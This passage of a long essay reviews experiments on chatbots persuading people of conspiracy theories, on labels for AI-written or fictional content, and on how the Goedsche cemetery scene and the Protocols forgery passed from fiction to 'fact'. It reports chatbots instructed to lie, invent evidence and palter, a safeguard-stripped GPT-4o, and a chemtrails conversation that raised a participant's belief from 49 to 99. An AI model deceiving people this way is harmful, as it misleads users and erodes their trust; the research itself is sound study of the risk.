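In the thriller, Dr Hale gives every reader the same lecture, but a chatbot can ask what a person already suspects and tailor its argument to the answer. Costello and colleagues measured how well this works when the chatbot presents its claims as true. Because the chatbot made seemingly sincere arguments instead of telling stories, the experiments can't show whether fictional framing protects anyone. They do show how much AI-written conspiracy content can change beliefs without that framing, which provides a baseline for judging whether framing reduces the effect.

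The team first released the research in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reported three studies with 2,724 American participants. The current version adds a fourth study, bringing the total to 3,996 participants. Average belief changes in the first three studies differ by at most 0.3 points between the two versions.

### How the conversations worked

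Participants rated a theory of their own choosing before and after talking to the chatbot. An AI model first checked that they sounded unsure of the theory, and anyone who didn't sound unsure could try once more. The researchers kept only those who started between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. Ana thinks the claim about the tracking device is silly, so she couldn't have taken part with that theory, and neither could someone who was convinced of it.

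The team calls arguing for a theory "bunking" and arguing against it "debunking." In the first three studies, the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. People could send it up to ten messages, and the whole session took less than half an hour on average.

The chatbot's instructions described a research study on persuasion. They required it to address the person's own theory, be as persuasive as possible and not fall back on a neutral explanation, and they explicitly allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The research description gave the chatbot a respectable reason to make false claims, but participants knew only that they would be talking to an AI assistant and had no warning about those claims. In Carl's thriller, by contrast, the reader also knows about the fictional frame.

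One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot endorsed the theory at once, citing "classified documents" and laboratory findings of metals in the air. The participant's rating rose from 49 to 99, and in their last messages they called on people to demand an end to the spraying. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, but most people changed their minds far less.

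### Belief change in the first three studies

The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to drop nearly all its safeguards. The second used the ordinary model. The third used the ordinary model with a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims even when arguing for something that never happened. An AI fact-checker also scored the chatbot's claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The accuracy scores in this table come from the January version:

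| Chatbot | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | Average accuracy, for | Average accuracy, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Ordinary, truth-constrained | +4.6 | −11.0 | 90 | 91 |

Without the truth constraint, the chatbot raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. The ordinary model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the modified one, which tried to persuade people in 97% of these conversations.

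The averages don't show how differently people changed. In the first study, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking persuaded a smaller number of people to give up their theory more fully, while bunking persuaded many that theirs might have some merit. The scale may explain part of this difference. The average starting rating was 55, and anyone who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points, so slightly more people probably lacked room to rise that far than to fall that far.

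People also liked the chatbot better when it argued for their theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it gave them more new information. They saw both chatbots as about equally unbiased, although about 20% of the claims for the theories scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 10% of the claims against them. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among the people the chatbot had misled.

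Belief in other common conspiracy theories also rose slightly, though the conversation hadn't covered them. The *X-Files* episode and *Leave the World Behind* had no noticeable effect on how suspicious people were in general. The chatbot may be more persuasive, or questioning everyone both before and after the conversation may have made a smaller change detectable.

### How true facts can mislead

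The truth constraint cut the average rise in belief by more than half. The chatbot tried to argue for the theory in only about 85% of conversations. In the rest, it often started out in favour, then presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which pulled down the average.

A short calculation separates the two effects. In the January version, belief rose by 4.83 points overall. If *x* is the average rise when the chatbot did argue for the theory, then:

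0.854*x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.83

This gives *x* ≈ 8.1. When the chatbot kept to its task, it still raised belief by about eight points while making mostly accurate claims. According to the January version, the chatbot in these conversations was 67% less effective than the ordinary chatbot and 58% less effective than the one without safeguards. But eight points is about 68% of the ordinary chatbot's effect and 59% of the effect without safeguards, so 67% and 58% look more like the share that remained than the share that was lost.

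The eight points may make the truthful chatbot look better than it was, because it gave up arguing for some theories that were probably the easiest to disprove. To allow for this, the researchers generated opening replies for both sides of each theory and compared only the theories that the chatbot would argue both for and against. Arguments against the theories still changed belief by about three points more than arguments for them.

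People can mislead others with accurate claims by choosing them selectively, which psychologists call paltering. A chatbot could tell Ben that vets inject identification chips into pets, that drug companies have paid large fines for misleading marketing, and that the vaccine's manufacturer keeps parts of its process secret. All of these claims can be true without making it more likely that the vaccine contains a tracker. The chatbot would mislead Ben by leaving out context, such as how large a pet chip is and that it can't track a pet's movements.

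Costello and colleagues found signs of this in all three studies. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points respectively. These conversations weren't a random selection, though, because some theories have more true material behind them. On the Kennedy assassination, for instance, a chatbot could accurately cite the congressional committee that thought a conspiracy was probable.

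A fiction label helps readers as little with paltering as it did with the real footage in *JFK*. If Dr Hale mentions the pet chips and the fines, Ana can look them up and confirm them, but knowing that the book is a novel doesn't help her see what the author left out.

The instruction to make only accurate claims is also hard to apply to fiction, because a chatbot can't follow it while describing a scientist who finds a transmitter that doesn't exist. The chatbot's maker could limit the instruction to claims about the real world, but someone would then have to decide which of Dr Hale's sentences make such claims. The instruction worked well for arguments, but nobody seems to have tested a version for stories.

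### Corrections straight afterwards

The researchers had misled hundreds of people, so they corrected the false claims before participants left the study. Participants first read that the chatbot might have given them false information, and answered questions to show they understood. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in detail.

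After the correction, belief was lower than before the experiment, by 5.8 points in the first study and 3.2 in the second. This makes sense because participants had started out unsure, and most had probably never had anyone go through the evidence on their theory with them. The correction cancelled the earlier claims and was also an argument against the theory itself.

People who heard only the arguments against their theory are a better comparison. Their belief fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points, so people who first heard the case for it ended up roughly 6 and 10 points higher than they might have otherwise. The comparison is rough because the correcting chatbot had different instructions, and the people who first heard the case for their theory had also learned that they had been deceived. Still, it suggests that some of the first conversation's effect may have remained, even though belief fell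 below its starting point.

The correction also came under nearly ideal conditions. It arrived within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had read, and followed an admission that the chatbot had misled them. People who finish a thriller get no such correction. Ana would have to look for a fact-check of the tracker claim herself, and a general one might not mention Dr Hale's microscope.

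Because everybody received the correction immediately, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The best hints come from research on other topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for positions on British political issues and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If conspiracy beliefs faded at the same rate, a rise of 13.6 points would shrink to about five. The effect could also grow, as some experiments with fiction have suggested, but testing that would mean leaving people misled for weeks, and an ethics board would probably object.

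### Believing a theory and passing it on

People's intentions to share their theory changed less than their belief in it. One likely reason is that most people were still far from certain. Someone who moves from 55 to 69 has gone from undecided to thinking the theory is probably true, which may not be enough to make them tell friends about it. Sharing a false story can also damage a person's reputation, a risk they don't take by privately changing their mind.

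This is mildly reassuring about arguments, but it may not apply to fiction. People can recommend a thriller or post a good scene from it without believing it, and their friends won't think less of them. Fiction could therefore be shared widely even if it hardly changed beliefs.

### Four models and their willingness to argue

In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues tested four models to see whether GPT-4o was unusual in following instructions to argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations. The other three did so in 88–97%.

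The AI model that judged compliance agreed with human judges 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a compliance rate of 21% from one of 88%, but small differences among the other three models may not mean much. In the first three studies, the researchers judged only the chatbot's first reply, because later replies depend partly on what the person says. A model can therefore count as compliant and later argue against the conspiracy theory, as the truth-constrained chatbot sometimes did.

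GPT-5.2's result shows that a capable model doesn't have to comply with such a request. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's current models, which have replaced GPT-5.2. The rates also come from requests for an argument, made by researchers who told the model about a study on persuasion. They therefore don't establish how often a model would write Carl's thriller, which matters for judging the creative-writing exception.

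### What a fictional frame would change

If Ana read Dr Hale's chapter instead of talking to one of these chatbots, nobody would be telling her that the claims were true, the case wouldn't address her own doubts, and she couldn't answer back. Some studies have removed one or another of these features from chatbot conversations, but mostly when the chatbot was arguing against conspiracy theories.

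Replacing the conversation with a single message seems to matter least. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue against it. In one of their two experiments, some people instead read a single message written for them. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to all of it. The loss was a little larger in the British political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. Conversations there were 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed message, which means the message had 66–71% of the conversation's effect.

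The evidence on tailoring is harder to interpret. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also tested a fixed list of facts about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and, in a second experiment, about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both experiments, the chatbot lowered belief by about seven points compared with an irrelevant conversation. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list did, so the list itself had an effect of only about one point. The list didn't address each person's reasons for believing, but it also didn't argue for a conclusion, and little was known so soon after the events. The difference between the chatbot and the list therefore can't be attributed to tailoring alone.

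A fictional story can still be tailored to its reader. Carl could tell the chatbot what a particular friend is worried about and ask for a thriller whose hero shares those worries. Unlike published novels, AI-written ones can be adapted to each reader in this way at almost no cost. This is one reason older research on fiction may underestimate how persuasive AI-written stories are.

Presenting the content as true probably matters most, because readers treat something as evidence only if they think it is real. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points when it could use facts and arguments, but by only 3.8 points when researchers told it to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. Without them, the chatbot used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and greater use of stories was not linked to greater belief change.

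That is limited evidence, because a short anecdote in a chat is much less absorbing than a thriller, and the comparison of stories with other tactics was only a correlation. People who already believe a theory may also need strong evidence to give it up, while a vivid scene might persuade someone who is unsure. Dr Hale also offers evidence, although Ana knows it is invented.

Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them does not tell them that its evidence is invented. *Just the Facts* found no clear reduction in the chatbot's effect when participants learned beforehand that it would try to change their minds, or when the researchers described the exchange as a debate. However, those comparisons could reliably detect only a reduction of about half or more. A smaller reduction would be consistent with *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which showing people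 the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions made it less persuasive, although a simple label did little.

These figures allow a rough guess about somebody who is unsure of a theory. Suppose a fixed text keeps 70% of a conversation's effect, and readers discount invented evidence so thoroughly that only 35% of that remains, as when the chatbot had no facts to use. The 13.6-point rise would then shrink like this:

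13.6 × 0.70 × 0.35 ≈ 3.3

So a fictional version might raise belief by about three points. This guess uses figures from debunking, assumes that the losses multiply, and leaves out any persuasive effect of suspense or sympathetic characters. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

It may also be too low. Readers who knew that the mall story was fiction rated psychiatric patients as more dangerous by 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. On a 100-point scale, that is a rise of about 17 points, which is more than the chatbot produced with conspiracy theories. Fear of psychiatric patients is a very different belief, and readers had little reason to resist it. But an argument that people take as true doesn't necessarily change beliefs more than a story they know is invented.

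### Persuasion that comes up in passing

Participants in all these chatbot experiments discussed the disputed claim directly, whereas readers of a novel mostly come across its claims while following the story. A chatbot that works its arguments into conversations about other topics might be a closer comparison to fiction.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same before having one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

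Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. These percentages are shares of people, whereas the 13.6 points that Costello and colleagues found are on a belief scale.

Hidden persuasion may have had little effect because people encountered little of it. Most people rarely bring up a particular economic policy with a chatbot, so some may have seen only a few covert arguments in the eight weeks, or none, whereas everyone in the open-conversation group saw the arguments. The experiment measures how much covert persuasion achieves when users choose what to talk about, which is the practical question for chatbots, but not how much one hidden argument affects someone who reads it.

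That difference matters for claims made in a plot. A novelist chooses the subject, so Ana can't finish the thriller without hearing about vaccines. If the covert chatbot failed mainly because its subject rarely came up, we can't infer much about her from the result. If it failed because people hardly notice an argument made in passing, Dr Hale's stray remarks about health policy should be just as weak.

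The experiments with planted facts are evidence against the second explanation as a general rule. A single phrase about the Atlantic raised the share of false answers by about 32 percentage points, even though nobody was paying it much attention. But those readers mostly had no view to defend, whereas the covert chatbot argued against an opinion the person already held. Together, the results suggest that a passing remark can supply a fact when the reader has no opinion about it, but does much less to change an existing opinion. For example, readers would have no opinion about the vaccine's storage temperature, but most already have one about whether health officials can be trusted.

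The tracker doesn't fit either description well. Most readers have a view about it, but the whole thriller is about it, so it isn't hidden in the background. In that respect Dr Hale's lecture is more like the open conversation, though it isn't tailored to the reader and doesn't claim to be true. A thriller about something else that mentioned the tracker once in passing would be closer to the covert chatbot.

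Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger persuasive AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not carried over into the real world. This applies to conspiracy theories too, since the people who discussed theirs with GPT-4o had signed up for a study, and few others would spend twenty minutes with a chatbot set up to mislead them.

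Fiction finds an audience more easily than these chatbots do, because people buy and watch conspiracy thrillers for fun. A story that raises belief by three points among a million readers could matter more than a chatbot that raises it by fourteen points among the few thousand people who talk to it. That depends on the readers, though, since conspiracy fiction may mostly attract people who already suspect a plot or who would never take one seriously.

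## Readers told that a text is AI-written or carries no evidence

Ana knows that Dr Hale's evidence is invented, whereas the people who talked to GPT-4o had no such warning. In some recent experiments that fall between these cases, researchers told people that an AI had written a message, that a video was fake, or that a story was irrelevant to the question they had to answer. These notices give people different reasons for doubt, and none of them means the same as "this is fiction".

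### Policy messages labelled as AI-written

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have set similar requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025). Part of the motive is fear that AI will be too persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels make AI-generated messages less persuasive.

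In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The team chose policies on which few people have firm views and corrected the factual errors. Some participants read that the message came from an expert AI model trained in US policy, and others that it came from a human policy expert. The rest learned nothing about the author. Everybody rated their agreement with the policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and Gallegos and colleagues report these averages:

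| Stated author | Average rise in agreement | Readers who believed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 94.6% |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 89.3% |
| None | 9.35 | – |

The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points after adjusting for earlier opinions and the topic, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). At the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the message's effect. This estimate is much more precise than the one from the British experiment with the mall story, which couldn't rule out that a fiction label removes a third of the effect.

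The label may not have given readers a good reason to doubt the message, though. The message about athletes cites the revenue of college sports, and that figure is just as relevant if an AI looked it up. The label also described the AI as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical label might have a different effect, and that people might mind AI authorship more if the message relied on personal appeals.

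Ana can tell from the word "novel" that Dr Hale's experiment in Carl's thriller didn't take place. Putting "written by AI" on the cover wouldn't help her judge that, because a human novelist would have invented the experiment too. So we can't conclude from this study that fiction labels don't work either.

Evidence is mixed on whether conversations about conspiracy theories change beliefs less when people think they are talking to an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and the drop was larger among those who thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite another study of such conversations in which the source label made no significant difference.

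### Labels on misleading images

AI labels seem to help more when the AI's involvement bears on whether the claim is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading.

In the first experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

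A photograph of a politician being led away in handcuffs is evidence of an arrest because somebody had to be there to take it. It stops being evidence once people learn that an AI made it, whereas the college sports revenue described in a policy message is the same whoever wrote the message. Dr Hale's microscope scene is more like the photograph, so a fiction label may help Ana more than the AI label helped readers of the policy messages. Every participant in the experiments saw a post, so the results don't show what share of the images' influence the labels removed.

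The plain AI label had no reliable effect on whether people said they would share the post, but the "manipulated" and "false" labels made them less willing to share it. People may share a striking picture even when they know an AI made it, just as they might recommend a thriller they know is fiction.

Other research suggests that AI labels are a crude way to guide readers' judgments of accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, report that labels had limited effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy. Researchers quoted by The Debrief found that disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

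### Deepfake videos with a warning

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video of somebody saying or doing something they never said or did. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made one in which John Carter, an invented local official, admits to taking a bribe.

In the second of their three experiments, some viewers first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some read a specific warning that this video was one, and others got no warning. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everybody then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. These are the results for the control group and the groups that saw the deepfake:

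| What people saw | People | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% |

Participants given the fake confession without a warning rated guilt 2.43 points higher than the control group did. With the specific warning, the gap was 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. Because the groups were small, the true percentage could be quite different.

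The video seems to have influenced even viewers who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who got the specific warning said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and just over half of them relied on what Carter said in the video to conclude that he was guilty.

A bigger problem is that Carter doesn't exist. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that few people watching a film would call a character innocent just because the film is fiction. Their participants may have treated Carter the same way, in which case the result would be weak evidence about false beliefs about real people. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule it out.

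A deepfake warning also suggests that someone tried to deceive the viewer. In that respect, it is more like the "lie" introduction to the mall story than a fiction label.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. Viewers who had read a warning thought the politician less guilty than viewers who hadn't, but guiltier than people who never saw the video.

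In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions reduced the video's effect by only about half. Some of the remaining influence may have been reasonable, since participants were warned only that the content was "likely to be false" and had no other suspect.

### Why a retracted claim still has influence

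A claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and removing a false claim from it leaves a gap. Without the politician, for example, the hit-and-run has no driver. People find such gaps uncomfortable, so they may fill them with any information they have, including the retracted accusation. Another explanation is that people weigh the claim against the correction by how reliable each seems, so a correction from a source they don't quite trust only partly reduces their belief in the claim.

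If the first explanation is right, some conspiracy stories should be much harder to discard than others. Suppose a thriller gives a reason why a real airliner vanished. A reader who rejects that reason has nothing to replace it with, and may think of it again whenever the airliner is in the news. The tracker claim doesn't explain anything Ana was wondering about, so she can reject it without needing a replacement. As far as I can tell from the experiments on fiction, nobody has compared the two kinds of story.

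Readers can see from a novel's cover that it is fiction before they read any of its claims, whereas most corrections come after the claim. This should give readers a better chance of keeping the claim out of their mental model altogether. But the deepfake viewers were also warned beforehand, and the video still influenced many of them.

### Stories about the wrong company

A guilt rating has no correct answer, so it is hard to say how much a fake accusation should influence it. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) used a task with a correct answer. Participants estimated what percentage of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively. They knew that every percentage was equally likely, so the best first guess was 50.

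Participants then saw one analyst's verdict that the company was good or bad, sometimes with a short "story" that, for example, praised the company's leaders. At first, they knew only that there was a 50% chance that the analyst meant a different company. After giving an estimate, they found out whether this was so. If the analyst did mean a different company, the verdict and the story were irrelevant, and the estimate should have gone back to exactly 50. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of a $30 bonus.

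The 1,500 participants came close to 50 after a bare verdict but less close after a story. When the information was irrelevant, their estimates stayed this far from 50 in the direction of the verdict:

| Version | Bare verdict | Verdict with story |
|---|---|---|
| Text and video combined | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Text only | 0.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Video only | 1.7 points | 5.2 points |

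In a further experiment, 1,000 people learned before watching the video that the analyst meant a different company. This is the closest match to a fiction label, because they knew from the start that the content was not evidence. The bare verdict still moved their estimates by 0.5 points, and the story moved them by 3.5. The story's extra influence was about 3 points, compared with 3.5 in the original video version, so knowing in advance made little difference.

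Musolff and colleagues explain this through memory. A story about a well-run company reminds people of other good companies, which makes them more optimistic before they consider the analyst's verdict. In an invented example, Ana starts at 50, the companies that come to mind raise her to 54, and the verdict raises her to 66. When she learns that the analyst meant a different company, she subtracts the 12 points she added for the verdict. She ends at 54 and thinks she is back where she started. A verdict without a story brings less to mind, so a smaller effect remains after the correction.

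Some of their evidence fits this account. People reported more vivid mental images after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant bare verdict (3.7 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Their tone of voice when describing the company aloud also followed the direction of the story more closely. But these results show only that the story stayed in people's minds. The researchers didn't measure which other companies came to mind.

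The account also predicts that a neutral description of the company will have less influence than praise or criticism. With neutral descriptions, the extra influence fell from 2.41 points to 0.87, which was no longer statistically significant. Musolff and colleagues conclude that the extra influence disappeared, but the drop of 1.54 points has a standard error of about 1.05, so it could easily be due to chance.

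People were only partly aware of the influence. Those who said they hadn't used the irrelevant story still moved about one point in its direction. In another experiment, people were slightly more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant bare verdict, although the estimates were worse.

The experiments are good evidence that a passage can influence people a little even when they know it is irrelevant. They are weaker evidence about fiction, because the "stories" were paragraphs of praise or criticism with no plot. The participants also knew nothing else about the companies, whereas Ana knows quite a lot about vaccines.

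If the memory account is right, a thriller would influence her through the real cases it brings to mind. Dr Hale's fight with the manufacturer might remind her of drug companies that hid side effects, and she could finish the book trusting the industry a little less. She has no memories of real vaccines with trackers in them, so the same process should do much less to convince her of the tracker claim.

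### Stories written by AI

Most research on fiction used stories by human authors, and it would be a poor guide to Carl's thriller if AI-written stories were much duller or much more gripping. In *Can AI tell good stories*, Chu and Liu (2024) had ChatGPT write its own versions of human-written stories from earlier studies. Across three experiments, the AI versions were often about as absorbing and persuasive as the originals. Readers were less absorbed in them in one experiment, but raised fewer objections to them in the other two. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's stories seem true to life because they are coherent, but that its lack of lived experience may limit its storytelling.

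A meta-analysis summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* found a similar pattern for persuasion in general. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 people, AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, though AI had less effect on intentions. It therefore seems reasonable to apply the older findings about fiction to AI-written stories, at least roughly. Chu and Liu's experiments used ChatGPT with GPT-4, and newer models may well write better stories.

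Telling readers that an AI wrote a story does seem to weaken its effect. In Chu and Liu's experiments, readers who saw an AI label were less absorbed, raised more objections and agreed less with the beliefs the story implied. Appel, Malecki and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such labels reduced absorption. A similar label did not weaken the policy messages, perhaps because an argument can rest on its facts, while a story depends more on the reader's sense that somebody has something to tell. Chu says in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* that people dislike a story they think an AI wrote, whether or not it did.

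Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no clear sign of that dislike. They had Claude write two stories of about 200 words and attributed them to Claude, to an American writer called J. Taylor, or to no one. The 254 readers rated the stories for qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. The average ratings were 4.52 out of 7 with Claude's name, 4.72 with Taylor's and 4.37 with no name, and these differences could be due to chance. Readers typically thought that Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on the story, compared with 6 for Claude.

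This doesn't contradict Chu and Liu, because Todasco and Cesare's study was too small to detect a modest effect and didn't measure absorption or belief. It also shows that people can miss a label even when it appears directly above a very short story. Of the 300 original participants, 43 couldn't correctly say afterwards what they had read about the author, though all but one of them had understood the story. A thriller's plot keeps reminding readers that it is fiction, but not that an AI wrote it.

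In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, people felt more empathy for stories that ChatGPT had based on their own experiences than for human-written stories chosen from a collection, with average scores of 4.30 and 3.96. When they knew who had written each story, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer significant. The study measured empathy rather than belief, but it suggests that a thriller tailored to Carl's friend could have more effect than a published novel. Telling the friend that an AI wrote it might remove that advantage, but Carl has little reason to do so.

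## Fiction and satire later circulated as fact

Even if Carl doesn't tell his friend that an AI wrote his thriller, the friend will still know it is a thriller, just as people who saw *JFK* at the cinema knew they were watching actors. Ben sees only a screenshot of Dr Hale's speech, so he has no clue that it is fiction.

Historians have traced a few cases like Ben's in detail. In most of them, somebody left out a label and also gave the text a false origin, such as a secret meeting or a leaked government study, so readers had a positive reason to take it as fact.

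### A cemetery scene becomes a rabbi's speech

In 1868 the Prussian writer Hermann Goedsche published the novel *Biarritz* under the pen name Sir John Retcliffe. In one chapter, Jewish leaders hold a once-a-century meeting at night in the old Jewish cemetery in Prague. Two men hiding nearby hear them discuss their progress towards ruling the world.

The scene is an antisemitic invention. Fink (2020), in *The importance of conspiracy theory in extremist ideology and propaganda*, credits the novelist Umberto Eco with noticing that Goedsche took its core from an 1849 novel by Alexandre Dumas. In Dumas's version, a secret society called the Illuminati meets to plot the French Revolution. Dumas was dramatising a conspiracy theory that earlier writers had put forward in earnest, so the plot had already gone from supposed fact to fiction before anyone presented it as fact again.

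Fink and Bernstein (1921), in *The History of a Lie*, between them follow Goedsche's chapter through these publications, among others:

| Year | Publication | Presented as |
|---|---|---|
| 1868 | *Biarritz* | Part of a novel |
| 1872 | Booklet, St Petersburg | A "legendary" story taken from a novel |
| 1872 | Polish edition of a book by Jacob Brafman, Lviv | Fact |
| 1880 | Catholic press, France | Fact |
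| 1891 | Newspaper, Odessa | A speech by a rabbi |
| 1904 | *Znamya*, a newspaper in St Petersburg | A speech by a rabbi |
| 1907 | Book by Grigori Butmi, St Petersburg | An authentic speech, with an English author vouching for it |

The 1872 booklet only weakly labelled the scene as fiction. Its foreword names the novel and mentions the author's "fantastic imagination", but it also says that the author didn't invent the legend, only collected its parts and coloured them brightly. A reader could accept all of this and still think that such meetings took place. In Lviv that same year, the scene appeared with no fiction label at all. Brafman's book already accused Jews of a secret plot to dominate the western Russian Empire, so its publisher could use the scene as extra evidence.

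Somebody also rewrote the text. In the novel, thirteen old men file in among the graves, a blue flame appears, and a devilish figure known as the "son of the accursed" comments from the side. The later version merges the conspirators' lines into a single speech by a rabbi. It still mentions the grave and the tribes of Israel, but it omits the flame, the devilish figure and the eavesdroppers, the parts that most obviously belonged in a novel.

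It isn't clear who did this. Bernstein blames Goedsche, and says he vouched for the speech some twenty years after inventing it. That can't be right, because by Bernstein's own account Goedsche died in 1878, ten years after the novel came out. Fink says Goedsche never claimed the meeting was real.

The confusion may come from a note that Butmi printed with the speech. Retcliffe was a German novelist's pen name, but the note describes him as the author of a political review published in London and as vouching for the speech's authenticity. It also dates the speech to 1869, a year after the novel was published.

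According to the same note, somebody had sent the French text to the Odessa newspaper's office so that readers could check the translation. Readers could have confirmed that the Russian matched the French, but not that a rabbi had ever said it.

Refuting the speech took far more work than inventing it. The JTA news agency report *Praha Grave Scene Called Invention* describes how Prague's Jewish community searched its own archives and those of its burial society, and found that no rabbi of the name given in the story had died or been buried there in 1869. The search would have been unnecessary if people had known the scene came from a novel.

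### A satire becomes the minutes of a secret meeting

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is presented as a record of meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to take over the world, but the meetings never happened. Much of the text comes from Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu* (1864). The Forward's *Century of Hatred* explains that Joly's book was a satire attacking the repressive rule of the French emperor Napoleon III. Joly had it printed in Belgium and tried to smuggle it into France. The police confiscated as many copies as they could, and a court sentenced Joly to fifteen months in prison, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*.

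Joly's book never mentions Jews, and nobody could mistake its conversation between two dead philosophers in hell for a leaked document. A satirist who makes a villain boast about fooling the public is criticising the ruler the villain represents. But a plagiarist can make the boast read as a confession by attributing it to a group of real people, with hardly any change to the wording.

*Znamya* first printed the *Protocols* in 1903, a few months before it printed the rabbi's speech. Promoters then used the speech as evidence that the *Protocols* was genuine, but Bernstein shows that both contain ideas from Goedsche's chapter. A reader who found them separately might reasonably have thought that independent sources agreed.

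Nobody knows who turned Joly's satire into the *Protocols*, or exactly when or why. Hagemeister (2008) argues that the popular account, in which the tsar's secret police forged it in Paris, depends on unreliable witnesses. One was Catherine Radziwill, who claimed that an agent had shown her the freshly made manuscript in the winter of 1904–5, more than a year after the text had appeared in Russia. Another was Alexandre du Chayla, who demanded a large fee to testify at a trial in Switzerland. The historian Norman Cohn, who was trying to expose the fiction, used du Chayla's story in a standard book on the subject. Cohn's wife, Vera, agreed in a letter that du Chayla was a swindler, but thought his account was too picturesque to leave out.

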